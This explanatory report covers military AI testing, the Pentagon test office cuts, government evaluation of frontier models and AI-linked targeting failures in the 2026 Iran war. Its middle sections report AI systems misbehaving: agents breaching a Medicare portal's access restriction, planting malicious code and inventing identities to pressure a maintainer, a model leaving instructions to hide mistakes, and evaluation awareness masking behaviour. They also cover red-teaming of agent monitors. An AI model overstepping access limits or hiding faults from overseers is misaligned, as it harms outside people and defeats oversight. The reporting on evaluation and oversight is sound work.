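### Why most alerts can be false

The share of real targets among the objects a system looks at affects the results as much as the system's accuracy does. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 2 per cent of the objects a classifier examines are real targets, and that it is right 95 per cent of the time on both targets and non-targets. For 1,000 objects, the results would on average be:

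| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Everything else | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alerts are real, or about 28 per cent (0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049)). The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of non-targets, but there are so many non-targets that false alerts outnumber real ones. For half of its alerts to be real, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2 per cent of non-targets.

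A developer's test can easily hide this. If the test set contains 500 targets and 500 other objects, the same classifier produces 475 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts are real. Even if the test was run honestly, a commander who reads that result will expect far too much of the classifier. The Department of Defense's manual defines an AI system's accuracy as its percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset". On the 1,000 objects in the table, a program that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate but miss every target.

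The classifier could still be very useful. An analyst who checks 68 objects instead of 1,000 saves a lot of time and misses one target in 20. The danger comes when somebody treats an alert as an identification without checking it.

### How accurate is Maven?

The most widely quoted test result for military AI is that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times repeated these figures in an article about the 2026 Iran war and added that Maven's rate falls below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. It attributed the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report.

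The Bloomberg story dates from 29 February 2024, and OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised it the same day, so the tests must be at least that old. A summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, adds that the human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It also says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, so the invented drone's weakness is quite close to a real one.

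It is unclear what the "60 per cent" figure measures. If Maven overlooked 40 per cent of the tanks, troops might run into an enemy they did not expect. If it mistook 40 per cent of the trucks for tanks, they might attack civilians. The figure also covers only the recognition of objects in imagery, one of the jobs the Maven Smart System now does, so it does not measure whether the system ranks targets sensibly.

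Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an older report of better performance, in which an early Maven algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. Maven probably did not get worse between the two reports. The tests may have used different images, objects and definitions of success, so the two numbers are not comparable.

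The newest published accuracy figures come from a 2026 book on Maven by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines. They also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. These figures may well describe older models than the 60 per cent figure does, since US forces left Afghanistan in 2021, but they are still good evidence that a result from one place may not hold in another.

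Other recent numbers measure volume. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. At 5,000 targets a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 50 errors daily.

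No newer overall accuracy figure seems to be public. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that the government won't tell people whether such systems work. The current version may be much better than the one in the old tests. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a long series of exercises. Soldiers who use a system repeatedly are likely to find many of its faults, but these exercises can't replace an independent test because the corps wanted the system and helped to build it.

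### The office that checks the testers

The Pentagon's test office oversees the services' tests of major programmes, sets policy and advises senior leaders, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Congress created it in 1983, after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, and it reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. An outside check is useful because a service that badly wants a weapon also employs the people who test it.

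On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left it with 30 and ended its contractor support within a week.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO-26-108859), published on 30 June 2026, examined the effects. By January 2026 the office had regained some posts and had 45 civilian posts in total. Its cyber assessment team had fallen from 10 posts to 5 and then recovered to 9, but its land warfare team had fallen from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

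The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then dropped from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO data. Some programmes had completed their testing, been cancelled or merged with others. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts 99 removals, including the Army's new rifle, in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The net drop is smaller, at 92, perhaps because the office also added a few programmes.

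A cancelled programme would have left the list anyway, so the loss of oversight is smaller than the drop suggests. The worrying removals are those where the office chose to stop overseeing a programme, especially if it did so because it no longer had the staff. The services must still test those weapons, but without the office's oversight.

The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had to cover more programmes, unfamiliar areas, or both. They pointed to electronic warfare as one gap. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the order had stopped work on the contract with the non-profit institute that stores it. They had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They believed all this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

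These staff are hardly neutral, since most of their colleagues had just lost their jobs. But the staffing figures and the interruption in data access don't depend on their opinions. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. The audit also covers weapons in general, so it doesn't show how many AI systems lost oversight.

The reorganisation also eliminated the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which had helped sponsor the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to test AI and other systems that keep changing after they enter service. Other staff may have taken over this work, but the office lost its dedicated unit just as AI was spreading through the department.

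### A route around the tests

The Pentagon can buy weapons faster through the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips some of the usual steps for developing prototypes and fielding new equipment. In February 2026 the test office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress gave it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational tests and live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at or with the real weapon.

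This is a possible risk rather than something a service has been found to do. Some of the other 95 or so efforts may be too small or too early to need the office's attention. But the office's legal mandate does not explicitly include middle-tier programmes, so a service that wanted less scrutiny could get it fairly easily. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should require the office to oversee these programmes.

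### The case for the cuts

Hegseth wrote in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require. He thought this work slowed the delivery of weapons, and that 30 civilians and 15 military staff could do what the law did require. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. He later described the general idea as accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. Late delivery can also lead to deaths, even when the weapon works.

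Parts of this case are reasonable. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. In December 2025 it had also criticised the Pentagon's test policies for not consistently bringing testers in early or having them test in short, repeated rounds, as MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports. Late testing causes delays because engineers have to redo finished work, and it suits AI particularly badly. But early and repeated testing requires testers, so this is an argument for changing how the office works rather than removing most of its staff.

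The Pentagon has published little evidence that the cuts made anything faster. As of May 2026 it had not provided the analysis behind them, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts. The testing office had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation affected testing. After the cuts, Congress passed a provision in the NDAA for 2026 requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to carry out its legal duties.

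Outsiders now have less to judge by because, by the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had taken the test office's unclassified annual reports off its public website and limited access to people with a department identity card. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is plausible, since the reports list faults in jammers, sensors and missiles, but the old ones had been public for years and any serious adversary has probably kept copies. Withholding future reports might protect more, but it would also make it harder for the public to learn that a weapon had failed its tests.

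## Can governments find out for themselves what the newest models can do?

Governments are in a weaker position when they judge frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, than when they test a drone before buying it. An army knows what the drone is for and can refuse to pay if it fails. With a frontier model, governments have to ask what anyone could do with it, including a hostile state or a criminal gang, and what it might do against its user's instructions. The answers matter to armed forces even if they never buy the model, because a commander who underestimates what an opponent's hackers can now do may leave a network badly defended.

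Like any supplier, the developer knows more about its models than the government does. It also holds the unreleased versions and the logs of what they did during training. A government can run its own tests, but it usually needs the developer's permission to do so before release.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name is still more familiar.

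The US CAISI and the UK AISI both get early access to models through voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In June the US president ordered a system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that as voluntary too. A company can therefore decline to hand over a model, and it decides for itself how to respond to a worrying result. The arrangement also depends on goodwill, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has probably weakened.

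Voluntary testing can still find real faults. In July 2025 CAISI's experts discovered two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI describes this as a success, and it probably was. But OpenAI had good reason to want those holes closed, and a finding that would delay a profitable release would be a harder test of the arrangement.

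CAISI has a small budget. IFP, a think tank that wants it to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million, while *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's company blog, puts it at $10 million for fiscal 2026. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day in October on reviewing its own records for misbehaving models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would last 20 to 30 days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

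CAISI also has a mixed mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks both evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It leads only unclassified evaluations, although it works with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on methods. This limit matters because developers may lack the data or expertise to test their models in classified areas, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether to move the centre or give it more authority.

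These institutes can examine some foreign models more easily than American ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without a testing agreement. Open-weight models also give a rough idea of what criminals will soon be able to run. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. A later evaluation of cyber skills found a narrower gap, but AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in capability. Neither institute can examine models that a rival government keeps secret.

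### What one British evaluation found

AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, can carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the simpler of which requires the model to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

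Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves a sequence of dozens of steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely, which it estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

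The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A military network ought to be well defended, so the result is fairly weak evidence of whether Mythos could attack one. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

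The test was still useful because it gave people evidence besides Anthropic's word. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, some of whom pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support that comparison, since GPT-5.5 also captured The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which makes Mythos less exceptional but no less dangerous.

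Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Mythos could not complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The caution was justified, because AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

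### Tests that run out

AISI also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't measure by how much because its tasks were too easy.

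The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a maximum task length. The limit makes models comparable over time, but it also means that the published figures understate what the models can do, and an attacker with money would use more than 2.5 million tokens.

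A test that a model always passes shows that the model is at least good enough to pass, but not how much better it is, which matters more to someone planning defences.

Evaluators can write harder tests, at least for now. The private evaluator Irregular asks models to break into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in which nobody has planted a weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 30 per cent of the medium ones, so the test can still measure improvement. But Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on only 14 per cent of the easy challenges, and a few more gains of that size would make the test too easy to measure further progress. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks, which would make its tests harder and more realistic.

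### Models that notice the test

A model could also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and examiners may not know whether it has occurred.

The public evidence from 2026 is weaker here than for exhausted tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, METR was concerned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might weaken the assessment of whether the model acts as its developers intend (its alignment). METR's doubt about the results is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour. *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report by The Geek, describes a related finding from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training,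 left instructions for later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. A model that hides mistakes from users might also hide them from testers, although the report doesn't establish that this one did.

Evaluation awareness undermines some test results more than others. A high score on a hacking test is fairly reliable evidence of skill, because a model can't take over a simulated network without it. A low score or a record of good behaviour is less reliable, because a model that knows it is being tested may hold back.

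Awareness could conceivably make a model look worse, too, because a model that recognises a simulation may have no reason to restrain itself. That could explain why, as AISI reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But agents had already done something similar to real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that in late July, during a routine cyber test with open internet access and some safety filters off, AISI found agents acting against outside people and organisations. Dunton reports that the agents had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

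That incident also shows why the obvious remedy, making tests more realistic, is risky. An agent with real internet access has fewer clues that it is being tested, but it can do real damage. AISI has since changed how it secures its evaluations and says there is more to do.

### How Australia learned of a breach

Even a perfect test before release would miss what a model does while its developer is still training or testing it. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was using the internet to research medical spending. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, denied it access to some information, the model got around the restriction and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called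 the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old records after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach.

The government was slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by day account based on documents released in November. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. A member of the minister's staff had asked whether anyone had told the institute, and suggested doing so because "we will get asked when they were advised". Affected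 agencies can also have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. In this case, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age reports. This is good evidence that the government depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach, but the breached system was an old portal for public statistics. A defence ministry watches its networks more closely and might have noticed the intrusion. The ministry would still have needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agent broke in and whether it had done the same elsewhere.

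Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had not yet looked at the evidence in its records. Fortune (2026) calls for a regulator that can investigate incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. It cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared OpenAI's limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to an aircraft maker limiting the inquiry into a crash.

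### Outsiders inside the companies

After these incidents, Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Companies had more control over earlier outside evaluations. For example, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

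Anthropic has gone further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

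Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

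OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each covering particular questions. Apollo, for example, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

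Some results had appeared by December. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, though it had reviewed such reports before it had staff inside the company. It also described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Even if Apollo's four months began on the day of signing, they would run until mid-March 2027.

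### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Executives from Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, so the accord covers the maker of the language model used in the system but not Palantir itself.

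The accord could make the companies more careful, but it does little to help a government find out for itself what the models can do. The outside auditors report to the company's board committee. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass their audits under quite different standards.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January as well.

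## What do two intelligence failures in the 2026 Iran war show?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That day an American strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In the spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. AI played a part in both cases, but it created only the error about the ship. The error about the school was a database record that nobody had corrected for about ten years.

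By late September the Pentagon had not published its own account of either case. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg, and some of them may have had reasons to shift blame.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

All public information about the ship seems to come from one CNN story, Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), published on 18 September. Repetition by many other outlets doesn't make the story better confirmed.

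US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had produced intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached a false conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear-weapons programme.

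The format probably mattered because, as Ynet points out, military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Readers normally take the format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence, but AI can produce the same format when nobody has.

The military then prepared to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the clearest breakdown of CNN's sources. Four people described the move to intercept, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Ynet attributes all three claims to all four sources, which makes the claims about boarding and aircraft look better supported than they are.

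Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). This late human check stopped the error before it did serious harm.

It is not clear why officials looked again. If such a check is a routine last step before boarding a ship, the safeguards worked, though very late. If officials checked only because someone had doubts about this report, the military was lucky.

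One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". Someone with access to the intelligence could know whether the report was false, but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The remark about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding party might have found ordinary goods and left, causing a diplomatic dispute rather than a battle. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions.

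CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If it could search secret databases, it was presumably running on a government network. If it was a public product, someone had put secret material into it, which would be a security breach as well as an analytical mistake.

It is also unclear how often this happens. One source said that the intelligence agencies had had other AI "hallucinations", which are false outputs that sound credible. Nobody has published a count, and making one would be hard because an agency discovers a false report only if someone checks it. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily.

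### What the sourcing rules would have required

US intelligence agencies already have standards that should make an error like this easier to catch. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, issues them as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203 covers analysis, and ICD 206 covers how analysts cite sources. Both took roughly their present form in 2015, before chatbots were in general use.

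ICD 203 expects analysts to:

- describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind a judgment;
- explain how uncertain the judgment is;
- separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumed or concluded;
- consider alternative explanations.

ICD 206 requires finished analysis to cite the sources it relies on, so that a reader can go back to them.

Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food factories use. An analyst who followed the directives would have cited the manifest for the pumps, explained that a chatbot had linked them to a nuclear programme, stated how confident he or she was, and mentioned the civilian uses. A commander who read that report would probably have asked for confirmation before sending aircraft.

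Citations help most when a chatbot has invented something, because anyone who opens the cited documents will find that the claim isn't there. They help less when it has drawn a bad conclusion from real documents, because the citations look fine and only someone who knows nuclear equipment would see the mistake. CNN's source called the error a hallucination, which suggests invention, but people also use that word for bad reasoning.

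It's unclear how far the directives applied to this report. They are written for the intelligence agencies, but Special Operations Command is a military command, so Pentagon rules would determine how much its analysts had to follow them. ICD 206 also covers finished analysis rather than raw field reports, and it is not public which kind this was.

ICD 203 and ICD 206 also don't explain how to check a chatbot's output. They mainly govern what a report must show its reader, so an analyst could appear to comply by citing a chatbot's sources without reading them. US officials told CNN that the government has no single set of rules for verifying AI output before anyone acts on it, and that different parts of the government use different tools under inconsistent safety standards.

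### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds on the first day of the war. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In it, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry describe a series of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

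Counts of the dead vary. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The UN News article *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) also reports more than 150 dead, but includes about 120 children. According to the newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

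Other figures are higher. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media reports that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, or 182 people. Military Times gives 168 as the total death toll, so someone may have confused the total with the number of children. The counts of 156 and 157 are probably the most reliable, since they agree closely and break the total down.

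There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. Shalev notes that only the United States used Tomahawks in this war, and that Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East and carried out the attack. As of September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

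### Ten years without a correction

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The change was easy to see from above:

- **2013:** satellite images show the building inside the compound.
- **2016:** a fence separates it from the base, it has its own entrance, and the school is open.
- **2018:** an image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
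- **2019:** an American analyst notes changes at the site.
- **December 2025:** dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard.

The school also had a website and was active on social media, as a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found.

The analyst's note never reached the people who chose targets. The analyst entered it in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, according to an earlier Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

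Accounts differ on what the analyst recognised. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about changes at the site. The New York Times reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The difference matters because noticing changes might have led only to another look, whereas recognising a school should have taken the building off any list of targets.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. GAO said in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. A single correct entry could therefore have moved the school from the target list to the no-strike list.

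Correcting thousands of entries is a much bigger job. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence began updating several thousand old records of targets there. The critical ones alone took more than a year, Bloomberg reported. Centcom could not have updated its Iranian target records in the last days before the war, but its planners had known for years that they might have to fight there.

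### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to decide on targets. In past conflicts, staff spent hours working on lists of proposed targets, but with the Maven Smart System this took several minutes.

Analysts first updated the records of the targets they considered most important, according to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian summary of a CNN story from July. These were mostly mobile targets, such as missile launchers, and sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces, and planners expected to hit them first. This order made sense if there was time to update the records of fixed sites before attacking them. But the attack was so large that it reached fixed sites with old records on the first day.

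CNN's three sources said that the targeting system did mark some of those records as years out of date and in need of review, and that a senior officer had to approve each such target before it went on the list. Commanders approved some anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

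This is hard to reconcile with one of Bloomberg's findings. The New Indian Express reports that, according to the officials, confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through every stage of review. Reviewers may not have treated the warning as evidence that the record was wrong, because it showed only that the record was old, as many others were. A warning that appears on a large share of targets gives little information about any one of them, and people in a hurry soon learn to click past it.

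Centcom also had an optional procedure called target vetting, in which reviewers test the intelligence behind a target by looking at new imagery and at any disagreement about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted this one. If it did, the reviewers either lacked recent images or did not look at them closely.

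### What Centcom expected of Maven

Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI, according to the officials involved in the inquiry. These staff expected the software to point out old information and contradictions in the intelligence on possible targets. The officials could not explain where this belief came from.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

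According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame rather than AI, because people had fed old data into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, also thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

These views are compatible with what Bloomberg reported, because software can work as designed while its users misunderstand what it does. The users had an expertise gap in that they did not know what the system checked and what it left for them to check. This gap may also have led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts.

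Everyone involved also has a reason to favor a particular account of what happened. Palantir wants to sell Maven, and officers who approved the target would look better if the software had misled them. The full inquiry might settle the matter by showing what staff were told about Maven in training and what they saw on screen.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war, though it is not an admission of fault. A buyer who had tested Maven on records known to be outdated would have found that it did not flag them, and could have asked for the feature earlier.

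Even so, another warning might not have saved the school, because commanders had reportedly already overridden one. To make a difference, the software would have had to identify the building as a probable school, for instance by comparing the record with recent images or a public map.

### The missing reviewers

Civilian-harm specialists were supposed to provide that kind of information. They map where civilians live and gather, estimate how many may be present, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, and the Biden administration then expanded this work.

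The US military once had about 200 people working on civilian protection, including roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Hegseth cut the workforce by around 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from 10 people to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts.

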